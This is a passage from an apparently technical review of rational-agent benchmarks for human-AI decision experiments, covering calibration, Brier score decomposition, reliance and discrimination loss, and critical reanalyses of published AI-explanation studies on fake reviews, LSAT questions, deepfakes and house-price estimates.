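If the researcher had recorded only whether Ana and Ben wanted to salt, their answers would have been identical. Both would have had a calibrated score of −7.96, and Ben's optimization loss would have appeared as belief loss.

Yes-or-no answers hide optimization loss more generally. An agent who sees only a participant's choice between two actions has four rules available: copy the choice, reverse it, always take one action, or always take the other. Neither fixed action can beat the rational baseline. Copying and reversing have the same combined score as the two fixed actions, so if copying beats the baseline, reversing must fall below it. Calibration therefore can't improve yes-or-no choices that already score above the baseline, so their optimization loss is zero whatever the participants believed. This is why the hiring decisions in the fantasy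 sports experiment showed no optimization loss. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* recommends asking for probabilities, with a proper scoring rule, partly because finer answers contain more information.

With finer answers, however, the researcher usually has to group similar reports into bins. A bin from 0 to 10% would merge Ben's two reports and again turn his optimization loss into belief loss. Very narrow bins lead to overfitting, as they did with the coin-flip reviews, and make random answers look informative. Wu and colleagues used bins two percentage points wide and simulated 2,560 answers for each type of chart. That is about 50 answers per bin if they were evenly spread, which is few enough for some overfitting.

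Isotonic regression does not require choosing bins. It finds the calibrated probabilities that best fit the data while never falling as the reported probability rises. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses it to split scores into non-negative parts. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, compared it with binning on image classifiers that choose among 100 classes. Binning reduced average accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%, while isotonic regression kept it at 77.0%. Classifying images into 100 classes is a harsher test than an experiment with two states, but the result shows how much information crude bins can destroy. But if a participant reads the forecasts backwards and reports a high risk on safe days, isotonic regression assigns every report the same probability. The belief loss would then equal the full value of information, even though the participant had told the cases apart.

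Pooling people who use the scale differently causes a similar problem. Suppose Carla reports 8% for the narrow forecasts and 20% for the wide ones. Ben and Carla both score −5.69 when the researcher calibrates their answers separately. If the researcher pools their answers, a report of 8% could mean a risky day (from Ben) or a safe one (from Carla), and the calibrated score falls to −6.82. Half the value of information then appears as belief loss, although neither Ben nor Carla has any such loss.

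Calibrating each person separately would solve this, but 32 answers from one person are too few to estimate what each of their reports predicts. The meaning of a person's answers may also change during the experiment. When Kale and colleagues asked participants how they had used the charts, many described switching strategies along the way.

### The same split in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have long separated the information in a forecast from the accuracy of its stated probabilities. They often use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes:

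Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

**Reliability** is the average squared gap between each reported probability and how often the event follows that report. A high value means poor calibration, despite the name. **Resolution** measures how much those frequencies vary around the overall frequency of the event. **Uncertainty** is the score from always forecasting the overall frequency.

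When the payoff is 1 minus the Brier score, these terms match the quantities that Wu and colleagues define:

| Brier score term | Rational-agent term |
|---|---|
| 1 − uncertainty | Rational baseline from the prior alone |
| Resolution | Calibrated score minus the baseline |
| Reliability | Optimization loss |
| Value of information − resolution | Belief loss |

Forecasters call a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, that is, if it scores above the rational baseline. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the split to every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief earns the highest expected score) for any finite number of outcomes. He also proves that recalibrated reports earn the highest expected score obtainable from the original reports.

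Bröcker adds that a better-informed forecaster can still score worse if poor reliability outweighs the better resolution. Similarly, in an experiment, an explanation might help participants tell cases apart but also make their reports too extreme, leaving the average score unchanged. The researcher would see no effect unless they split the score into reliability and resolution.

Reliability alone is a poor guide too. Ana's reports are almost perfectly reliable, since it freezes on 7.96% of the days for which she reports 8%, but they don't help identify those days. In the comparison by Resin, one version of binning gave the lowest calibration error of all the methods but more than doubled the Brier score.

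Belief loss is similar to refinement loss in machine learning, which *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines as the loss from giving the same probability to cases that turn out differently. Some refinement loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect reader of the forecast can't know whether a particular night will freeze. Belief loss excludes this unavoidable part because it is measured from the rational benchmark instead of from perfect foresight.

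The size of each loss also depends on the payoff. If the researcher scores Ben's reports with the quadratic score instead of the salting payoff, Ben captures 40% of the value of information, with 43% lost to optimization loss and 17% to belief loss. The belief loss appears because Ben gives the same report for a 0.6% risk and a 4.8% risk. That difference doesn't matter for salting, but it does for a score that rewards exact probabilities.

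### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

When participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, researchers can split the loss in another way. In their 2024 framework for measuring reliance on AI, Guo and colleagues define a person's **reliance level** as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They leave out cases where the two agree because the final answer doesn't show whom the person followed.

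Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting bad advice, which counts as relying on it too much under this definition. The definition also depends on outcomes people couldn't have known. Someone who follows advice with a 90% chance of being right has chosen well, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

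Guo and colleagues instead imagine an ideal agent who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but can choose the cases. This constrained agent ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI is expected to do than the person, and follows the AI on those at the top of the list. If *M* is this agent's score and *R* is the benchmark without the constraint, the loss splits as follows:

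*R* − *B* = (*R* − *M*) + (*M* − *B*)

The first bracket is the **reliance loss**, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The second is the **discrimination loss**, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between *R* and the rational baseline, which here means always following the better of the human and the AI.

Take four cases with yes-or-no answers in which a participant and the AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. The participant follows the AI in three of the four:

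| Case | Chance AI is right | Chance participant is right | Ideal agent follows | Constrained agent follows | Participant follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | AI | AI | AI |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | AI | AI | AI |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | Own answer | AI | Own answer |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | Own answer | Own answer | AI |
| Expected correct answers | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The participant's expected score is 2.4 correct answers, which is above the baseline of 2.2 from always following the AI but 0.6 below the benchmark. Of this shortfall, 0.2 is reliance loss, because an agent who has to follow the AI three times must do so once when the participant's own answer is better. The other 0.4 is discrimination loss, because the participant followed the AI on case D instead of case C, where its advice was more likely to be right.

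Measuring reliance in payoffs also shows when the wrong reliance level hardly matters. If the AI had a 0.49 chance of being right on case C, following it would lower the constrained agent's payoff by only 0.02. The participant would still follow the AI three times instead of twice, but the reliance loss would be almost zero.

The ideal reliance level is a good target only for people who can tell the cases apart. Someone who can't and always follows the AI gets 2.2 answers right, with a reliance loss of 0.8 and a discrimination loss of zero. Suppose a trainer persuades this person to follow the AI half the time, as the ideal agent does, but the person picks those cases at random. The reliance loss disappears, but the expected score falls to 2.0. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one of the losses will probably affect the other.

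You can't tell from a large discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. The framework also assumes that people choose one answer or the other, so it doesn't suit a task such as estimating a house price, where they can settle on a figure in between. Since the ideal and constrained agents both rely on estimated probabilities, overfitting can inflate both losses.

*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) applies the same method outside AI advice. Participants worked with noisy estimates and decided which ones to measure again. The researchers computed the score of an ideal agent who remeasured what participants chose to remeasure but interpreted the results perfectly. They attributed this agent's shortfall from the optimum to participants' choice of measurements. The rest of participants' loss came from how they interpreted the results or from not knowing the prior.

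### From calibrated decisions to human-complementary value

The definition of human-complementary value also starts from a calibrated score, *R*(*H*). Guo and colleagues therefore measure what an explanation could add to the information in people's unaided decisions, rather than to the score people actually achieved.

Suppose an AI tells Ana and Ben whether each day's risk is low or high. The AI's human-complementary value is 2.27 points for Ana but zero for Ben, because his reports already separate the low-risk days from the high-risk ones. Judged by their scores alone, both could gain up to 2.27 points.

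This approach works only if people's decisions vary with the information they use, as Guo and colleagues assume in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*. Economists make a similar assumption in signaling models, where people's actions reveal what they know. The assumption is plausible when people report probabilities on a fine scale over many cases, but much less so when they make yes-or-no choices. If the researcher recorded only that Ben never salts, the data would not show what he knows, and the AI would appear to offer him as much as it offers Ana.

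The deepfake experiment meets this condition fairly well, because its 5,524 participants reported the probability that each video was fake in steps of one percentage point. Guo and colleagues estimated how much of the total value of information each set of answers contained. People's unaided answers contained about 15% and the AI's predictions about 65%. The answers people gave after seeing the AI's prediction contained only about 30%, so even with the best possible calibration, they held less than half the information in that prediction. This suggests a large belief loss, though some of it may come from pooling people who used the scale differently.

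In an earlier analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues found that whether the video showed a flickering face was the feature that would have added most to people's unaided answers and least to the AI's predictions. The AI was already using this clue well, but seeing its predictions only partly closed the gap for participants. It would therefore be sensible to test an explanation that draws attention to the flicker.

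## What reanalyses of published explanation studies found

Between 2024 and 2026, Guo and colleagues applied rational-agent benchmarks to data from several well-known experiments. The AI systems in those experiments are old: a word-counting classifier, an early language model that got a third of its law-school admission questions wrong, and a deepfake detector that was right about two-thirds of the time. The original results therefore show how people worked with such systems but don't predict how people would do with current ones.

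### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the rest. A linear classifier was trained on 80% of the reviews and labeled the remaining 320 with 87% accuracy. Each participant judged 20 of those 320, and 80 participants saw each version of the display.

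Some participants saw the classifier's label with a heatmap, which shaded the ten words that weighed most in its decision but didn't show which label each word counted toward. Others saw the label with two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random, to find out whether people respond to highlighting regardless of which words are shaded.

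| Display | Accuracy | Gain over label alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | |
| Label | 61.9% | |
| Label and random heatmap | about 69% | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Label and the statement "87% accurate" | 74.6% | |
| Classifier alone | 87.0% | |

The gains come from the 2026 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, and the accuracy for random heatmaps is inferred from the gain. Lai and Tan concluded that showing people a heatmap can raise accuracy nearly as much as telling them outright that the machine is good, while leaving them more control over the decision.

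The two reanalyses of this experiment seem to contradict each other. In 2024, Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal agent could barely improve on the baseline, and judged the task poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. In 2026, Guo and colleagues found a large theoretic value, which suggests plenty of room for explanations to help. The difference is in the baseline:

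| | 2024 reanalysis | 2026 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the better of human and AI | Act on the prior alone |
| Baseline score | 87% | 50% |
| What the ideal agent chooses between | The person's answer and the AI's | "Genuine" and "fake" |
| Room above the baseline | Small | Large |

Both findings can be true because the reviews contain a lot of information about which ones are fake, and the classifier had already extracted most of it. People without help were right 51% of the time, so the ideal agent gained almost nothing from their answers once it had the classifier's.

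The size of the theoretic value is less certain than its existence. Guo and colleagues estimate that people's decisions without an explanation were worth about 0.1 more than the prior, or about a fifth of the theoretic value. These figures imply a theoretic value of about 0.5 and a benchmark of 100%, meaning that a perfect reader would never mistake a fake review for a genuine one. Both figures are rounded, so the exact estimate may be lower. The classifier provides a safer figure. It correctly labeled about 87% of new reviews, and anyone could copy its answers, so the theoretic value must be at least 0.37.

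### Why random highlights helped

The gains in the table depend on the comparison group. The heatmap group was 10.6 points more accurate than the group with the label alone and 21.4 points more accurate than the group with no AI. The reported gain of 0.10 therefore matches a comparison with the label-only group, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the explanation.

Random highlights give participants no new information, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points. The real heatmap gives no new information either, so the gains from both must come from a smaller behavioral loss. The label-only group had a large loss to reduce, since participants scored 62% but could have scored 87% by copying every label.

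One explanation is that highlighting of any sort persuaded people to accept the label more often. Lai and Tan report that participants followed the classifier 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. With only two possible answers, someone who rejects the label is right exactly when the classifier is wrong. Given the classifier's 87% accuracy, a participant who follows the label 78.7% of the time, regardless of whether it is correct, would score 71.2% on average (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13). The heatmap group scored 72.5%. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67.3%, and the actual score was about 69%.

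Greater willingness to follow the AI can thus explain almost the whole effect, as well as the real heatmap's advantage over the random one. People followed the classifier 5.3 points more often with the real heatmap. That should raise accuracy by about 3.9 points even if they chose blindly when to follow it, and the actual difference was no larger. Lai and Tan read the advantage as a sign that people can interpret the highlighted words, beyond a placebo effect, but the real highlights may have been more convincing without helping anyone spot the classifier's mistakes.

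Another of Lai and Tan's results supports this reading. Participants who were told that the classifier was only 50% accurate still did better than those who were told nothing about its accuracy. If they had believed and understood the statement, they would have had no reason to follow the label. When participants were also told that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times," most of the statement's effect disappeared.

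The gains are fairly secure, but their intervals are probably too narrow. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if the 1,600 judgments in each group were independent, but only 80 people made those judgments, and some people trust an AI more than others. If people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the margins of error would grow from about 3 points to about 4.5. All three gains would still be distinguishable from zero, but not from one another.

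### Substitutes for people's own answers

In the 2024 reanalysis, Guo and colleagues also divided the participants' shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. Participants shown the heatmap and those told the classifier's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but those told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped participants recognize when the classifier was more likely than they were to be right.

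This is hard to accept as it stands, because the statement was the same for every review. Participants who saw it followed correct labels significantly more often than wrong ones, but they must have told them apart by reading the reviews. The heatmap group did not follow correct labels significantly more often. Perhaps the heatmap drew attention away from the rest of the text, or the difference between the groups is due to chance.

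Dividing the loss into two parts also requires each participant's own answer, which participants who saw a label never gave. Guo and colleagues instead model that answer as a draw from people's judgments of the same review. Suppose a participant ignores the classifier and guesses at random. The substitute answer is also close to a random guess, so it conflicts with the label on about half the reviews. In half of those conflicts, the participant's guess matches the label. The analysis would therefore record a reliance level of 50% for someone who never looked at the AI's answer. The substitutes affect only the division of the loss, not its total.

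### Law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, objected to experiments like the one on hotel reviews. They listed earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help and found that in nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. For their own experiments, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On 20 questions from a law-school admission test (the LSAT), the AI was right 65% of the time and people in a pilot study 67%.

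Participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a short argument for that answer, or arguments for its two most likely answers. In an adaptive version, participants saw the second argument only when the AI was unsure. All the groups with AI help did better than either the AI or people alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve performance further. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations lead people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct.

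In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues also found that participants followed the AI more often than an ideal agent would, but this excess accounted for little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Warning people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little unless it also helped them choose when to trust it.

The four answer options help explain why over-reliance lowered scores so little. When a person and the AI choose different wrong answers, the score is the same whichever answer the person submits. Suppose their mistakes are independent and each wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Out of 100 questions, only the AI would be right on about 21, only the person would be right on about 23, and they would give different wrong answers on about 8. An ideal agent could follow the AI in anywhere from 41% to 55% of these disagreements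 and get the same score. With two options there is no such range, because one of them must be right whenever the person and the AI disagree.

Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that show when the AI is likely to succeed, rather than how it reached its answer. That is sensible, but every group with AI help already saw the AI's confidence, which is information of this kind. The arguments unsurprisingly didn't reduce the discrimination loss. Bansal and colleagues condensed explanations from a test-preparation book for the correct answers and wrote supporting arguments of similar length and tone for the wrong ones. Participants could therefore detect a bad argument only by working through the logic of the question, which the test is designed to make difficult. Much of the discrimination loss may reflect how hard the questions were.

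### Beer and book reviews

The same experiments included an easier task, in which participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. Bansal and colleagues selected 50 unambiguous beer reviews and 50 unambiguous book reviews, on which the AI was 84% accurate. The AI's explanations highlighted influential words, and the expert explanations highlighted a convincing phrase chosen by one of the researchers. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the predicted label were added.

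The 2026 reanalysis by Guo and colleagues measures each explanation against the group that saw only the answer and the confidence:

| Explanation | Gain on book reviews (95% interval) | Gain on beer reviews (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the predicted label | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Highlights for both labels | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
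| Adaptive | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Expert | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Only the interval for highlights of both labels on beer reviews clearly excludes zero. This is weak evidence of harm, because eight independent comparisons of useless explanations would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

Some of the explanations contained information. For book reviews, an ideal agent who saw only the highlights for the predicted label could earn about half of the theoretic value. But people's decisions already contained nearly all the information an ideal agent could get from the highlights. Except for that type of highlight on book reviews, the explanations had almost no human-complementary value of their own. Guo and colleagues write that their framework, applied beforehand, would have predicted that the explanations would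 fail.

The hotel study gives reason to doubt that this prediction follows. A researcher applying the same test to random highlights would have expected no effect, but the highlights raised accuracy by 7 points.

How often people follow the AI may better explain both results. Highlights seem to have made people more willing to accept its answers in both studies. On hotel reviews, participants shown only the label scored 62% and the classifier scored 87%, so accepting more of its answers would raise their score unless they chose very badly which ones to accept. On beer reviews, participants shown the AI's confidence scored 89% and the AI scored 84%. Because there were only two possible answers, participants must have been right in most of the cases where they overruled the AI, so accepting more of its answers would tend to lower their score slightly. The same response to highlights could therefore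 produce a gain of 10 points on hotel reviews and a loss of a point or two on beer reviews.

People can resist this persuasion, as they did with the book reviews. When the AI was wrong about a review, people were 5% more accurate if they saw highlights for the predicted label than if they saw the AI's confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people. Participants also saw after every review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

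### Deepfake videos

In the deepfake experiment they published in 2022, Matthew Groh and colleagues showed participants an AI's predictions without any explanation, then let them revise their own estimates. According to *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people were right 66% of the time on their own and 73% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 65% of the time. This is a success by the usual standard, because people with the AI did better than either alone.

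The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues is less favorable. People's answers contained about 15% of the total value of information without the AI's help and only about 30% with it, compared with 65% for the AI's predictions.

People and the AI were about equally accurate, but the AI's predictions were more than four times as informative. This is possible because the shares measure the payoff that an ideal agent could earn from the reported probabilities under the quadratic score, not how often the answers were right. If half the videos are fake and both kinds of mistake are equally common, a yes-or-no answer has a value of 0.026 under that score at 66% accuracy and 0.053 at 73%. The value about doubles, in line with the rise from 15% to 30%. By the same calculation, the AI's yes-or-no answers would have been worth about as much as people's unaided ones.

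The AI's advantage must therefore come from its exact probabilities. It may have been right much more often when it was confident, and people failed to notice. But the estimate of its advantage could also be too high. The AI gave each video one probability, while many participants gave different answers for the same video. If only one video in the experiment received a rating of 83%, an agent who knows the frequencies in the data can tell from that rating whether the video is fake. People's answers are too varied to identify a video in this way. The increase from 15% to 30% compares two sets of human answers, so this problem affects it much less.

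The reanalysis also suggests that people used the AI's estimate without changing how they looked at the videos. Guo and colleagues found that, for most of the seven labeled features, how much each could add to participants' answers changed little after they saw the AI's estimate. People had made more use than the AI did of whether the video showed a person with dark skin, but the researchers warn that this doesn't mean the feature caused their answers.

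Guo and colleagues put the sample at 5,524 participants, but *Diverse Misinformation* gives 9,492 for the part of the experiment with AI help. Whether people or AI perform better depends on the detector. In a later comparison, *Is this real?*, one algorithm detected fake images of faces better than people did, but people detected fake videos better than another algorithm did.

### Asking for a probability or a choice

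In a 2021 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants read the profile of a criminal defendant and predicted whether the person would be arrested again, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some saw the AI's risk estimate from the start, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. They also found no uniform rule linking participants' probabilities to their yes-or-no answers.

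Guo and colleagues scored both probabilities and yes/no answers with the quadratic score and concluded that people are better at giving probabilities. Part of that advantage comes from the score itself, because the same belief has a higher expected score when reported as a probability. Someone who believes the chance of re-arrest is 60% expects to score 0.76 by reporting 60% but only 0.60 by answering yes, since a yes counts as a report of 100%.

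A fairer comparison uses the same kind of answer for people with and without help. Participants who had the AI's help gave probabilities that scored higher than those of people working alone, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. A researcher who had recorded only the yes-or-no answers would have concluded that the AI didn't help. The AI may have shifted many people's estimates in the right direction, but not far enough to change their answers.

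Guo and colleagues also report that people who answered before seeing the AI's estimate came closer to the ideal reliance level. This finding is doubtful for two reasons. First, when Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with clustered signals, they report a lower reliance loss for the other group, which saw the estimate from the start, so one of the two statements may be a mistake. Second, only people who answered first gave an answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The analysis uses substitute answers for the other group, which can distort the measured reliance level even if the two groups behave identically.

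### How many cases the ceilings rest on

These experiments collected thousands of judgments but used few distinct cases: 320 hotel reviews, 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 law-school questions. The number of cases matters more than the number of judgments for estimating a benchmark.

In the 2026 reanalysis, Guo and colleagues' coarsening procedure creates at least 20 groups. Each group has about 16 hotel reviews, or only two to three beer reviews, which is few enough that the agent could seriously overfit. Comparing training and test scores guards against this only if all the judgments of a given review are on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the training data already contain the right answer for every review in the test set.

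There is little doubt about the ceiling for beer and book reviews, because Bansal and colleagues chose reviews with a clear sentiment, so an ideal reader should get nearly all of them right. The same applies to the law-school questions, which have logically correct answers. The finding that over-reliance caused little loss on those questions also held when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with clusters. But no similar evidence supports the estimates of how much information each explanation contained by itself, such as the figure of one half for highlights on book reviews.

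Another problem with the hotel estimates is that Guo and colleagues had to regenerate the explanations. They estimate that heatmaps and similar reviews each held 40% to 50% of the theoretic value and 26% to 39% of the human-complementary value. Both ranges describe the regenerated explanations, so they apply to the originals only to the extent that the two sets are alike. The regenerated heatmaps should closely resemble the originals, because the classifier is linear and Lai and Tan chose the highlighted words by their weights, which is easy to repeat. The regenerated explanations can also affect the estimated ceiling, because the procedure first groups the reviews by explanation, but they can't affect the measured gains of 0.07 to 0.10, which depend only on participants' answers.

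These reanalyses all come from overlapping teams using closely related methods, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### Does more complementary information lead to larger gains?

If human-complementary value is a useful guide, AI advice should help people most on tasks where it adds most to what they already know. Guo and colleagues checked this with data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. In that study, 1,088 participants made 34,783 predictions on four tasks, giving their confidence before and after they saw an AI's. As in the deepfake experiment, the participants received predictions without explanations. The table gives errors as the average squared distance from the truth:

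| Task | Human-complementary value of the AI | Error alone | Error with AI | Reduction | Reduction as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 37% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the human-complementary value predicts how much people improve. The art task fits this conclusion, with the highest value and the largest reduction in error. The cities task doesn't fit, because people improved more than twice as much as on the census task and nearly as much as on the sarcasm task, even though the AI had the least to add. The correlation across the four tasks is about 0.7, which is too weak to establish a relationship from only four points.

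The last column, calculated from the other figures, roughly measures the share of the AI's additional information that people turned into better answers. The measure is rough because people can also reduce their error by stating more sensible probabilities, without learning anything new about the case. The share ranges from 12% to 37% across the tasks. A researcher therefore could not have predicted from the human-complementary value alone which of these four tasks would benefit least, although a value close to zero would have ruled out a large improvement.

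## Experiments designed around the benchmark

A reanalysis can't change the tasks used in published studies. The art and census tasks, for example, differ in how much the AI could add to people's own answers, but also in subject and difficulty, so any of these differences could explain why people improved more on one task than on the other. In a new experiment, a researcher can keep the task the same and vary only the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with house prices in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the published version of *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*. They built two AI models with nearly equal accuracy but different human-complementary value, meaning that one could add more information to people's own answers than the other.

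### Two models with similar accuracy

The researchers preregistered their analysis plan and recruited 421 people in the United States, who each estimated the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants judged all 12 houses alone, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Because every participant's own answer is on record, the analysis doesn't need the substitute answers that complicated the hotel study.

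Participants saw six features of each house. Four were easy to understand: the year of construction, living area, garage capacity and number of fireplaces. The other two, the year of remodeling and a rating of the material and finish, appeared as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values. The first model used all six features, and the second used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to lower its accuracy to the second model's level.

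| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the model alone | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Human-complementary value, in percentage error | 4.61 points | 2.00 points |
| Human-complementary value, in squared dollars | 6.5 × 10⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁸ |

An ideal agent who knew all six values would gain nothing from either model. The first model can help people more only because they can't tell what two of the values mean. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built this complementarity into the experiment, which they call a proof of concept. In a hospital, the researcher would first have to find out what physicians overlook, and the physicians might also have information that the model lacks.

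### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one model and one of three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with a SHAP explanation, or the prediction with SHAP and a new method called ILIV-SHAP. ILIV stands for instance-level information value, which is how much a single prediction adds to people's own answers.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals a house's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed. Since the change depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. ILIV-SHAP uses the same procedure but credits features for changes in an ideal agent's payoff:

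1. Calculate the prediction expected from the features revealed so far.
2. Give the ideal agent this partial prediction along with people's own answers, and let it respond as if the partial prediction were the model's real one.
3. Calculate the agent's average payoff on the cases for which the model makes the same full prediction as for this house.
4. Reveal another feature, record the change in payoff, and average over all orders.

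Suppose a model predicts a house price of $180,000 on average. For one house, the size adds $40,000 and the finish adds $20,000, so the model predicts $240,000. For simplicity, assume that the model is always exactly right, so the ideal agent adopts whatever prediction it receives, and that the payoff falls as the squared error grows.

| Features revealed | Prediction the agent receives | Squared error (thousands of dollars, squared) |
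|---|---|---|
| None | $180,000 | 3,600 |
| Size | $220,000 | 400 |
| Finish | $200,000 | 1,600 |
| Both | $240,000 | 0 |

Revealing the size reduces the squared error by 3,200 if it is revealed before the finish and by 1,600 if it is revealed after, for an average of 2,400. The average for the finish is 1,200.

The size gets twice as much credit as the finish, as it would under SHAP. This would be true even if people judged size perfectly and knew nothing about the finish. ILIV-SHAP and SHAP always give proportional scores if the payoff depends on squared error, the features' contributions to the prediction add up, and the ideal agent's estimate is linear in the prediction and the person's answer. People's answers then change all the scores by the same factor, so they don't affect which feature ranks first. ILIV-SHAP can therefore fail to pick out the features that people overlook, even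 though a reader might expect it to do so.

The scores in the experiment did not follow this pattern exactly. Guo and colleagues calculated them from other people's earlier answers. The display ranked the features by ILIV-SHAP, showed their SHAP values in dollars, and highlighted any feature whose score was worth at least 25 cents of a participant's bonus. On one sample screen for the first model, Feature Y ranked above the number of fireplaces, although it had moved the prediction less ($6,200 versus $13,300).

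### An explanation that helped with only one model

The table shows how much participants' average percentage error fell after they saw the AI's predictions, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Display | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| With SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| With SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |
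| All displays | 6.24 (5.99 to 6.50) | 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24) |

With the first model, adding ILIV-SHAP improved the result by about one point, while SHAP alone made no difference. With the second model, participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved about one point less than the others. Features X and Y always scored zero for that model, so the highlights could fall only on features that people already understood. Perhaps participants gave those features too much weight, but the experiment didn't test this.

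Random highlights had raised accuracy in the hotel study, but the house-price experiment had no group with random highlights to test for a placebo effect. The second model also provides a partial check for one, because if any highlighting were enough to help, ILIV-SHAP should have helped with both models.

Changing how SHAP assigns credit does not guarantee better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested eight SHAP variants, partly in trials where professional fraud analysts reviewed cases with and without explanations. None of the variants improved the analysts' performance.

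### Why the models differed so little

Guo and colleagues also conclude that people improved more with the model that had more complementary information, but the evidence for this is weak. The overall difference is 0.28 points, with a *p*-value of 0.555 after correction for multiple tests, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Only the participants who saw ILIV-SHAP improved more with that model. The other two groups improved slightly more with the model that had less complementary information.

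One likely reason is that much of the improvement didn't depend on complementary information. Participants' error fell by 5.96 points with the second model, which could add only 2.00 points to the information in their own answers. The other four points or so must have come from elsewhere, such as taking a second look at the house or correcting estimates that were consistently too high or too low. Either model could help correct such estimates.

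The bonus also gave participants little reason to extract the additional information. They lost $1 for every 3 × 10⁹ of mean squared error across their 24 estimates, and they had the AI's help for only half of those. An ideal participant would have earned about 5 cents more with the first model than with the second.

Participants also had to judge how far to trust the AI, whereas the ideal agent knows how reliable the person and the AI each are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that decision-makers who lack this knowledge can still guarantee an expected gain if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own, so that the AI tends to guess too high when they guess too low. Two models with the same human-complementary value may therefore differ in how safely people can use them.

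The benefit of ILIV-SHAP with the first model is less certain than its *p*-values suggest. They are 0.002 against SHAP and 0.010 against the prediction alone, which match a test that treats all 840 answers from the 70 people in the ILIV-SHAP group as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, neither difference would be significant at the 5% level, even without correction for multiple tests.

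The regression gives another reason to doubt the estimated improvements. As printed, it has a single term, shared by all six groups, for the change between the first and second rounds. A group whose estimates were more scattered in both rounds would then tend to get a larger estimated improvement, whether or not the AI had helped it more. Guo and colleagues may have used a fuller formula than the one printed. Comparing each group's actual errors before and after the advice would show whether some groups improved more than others.

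### Auditing a model for toxic training

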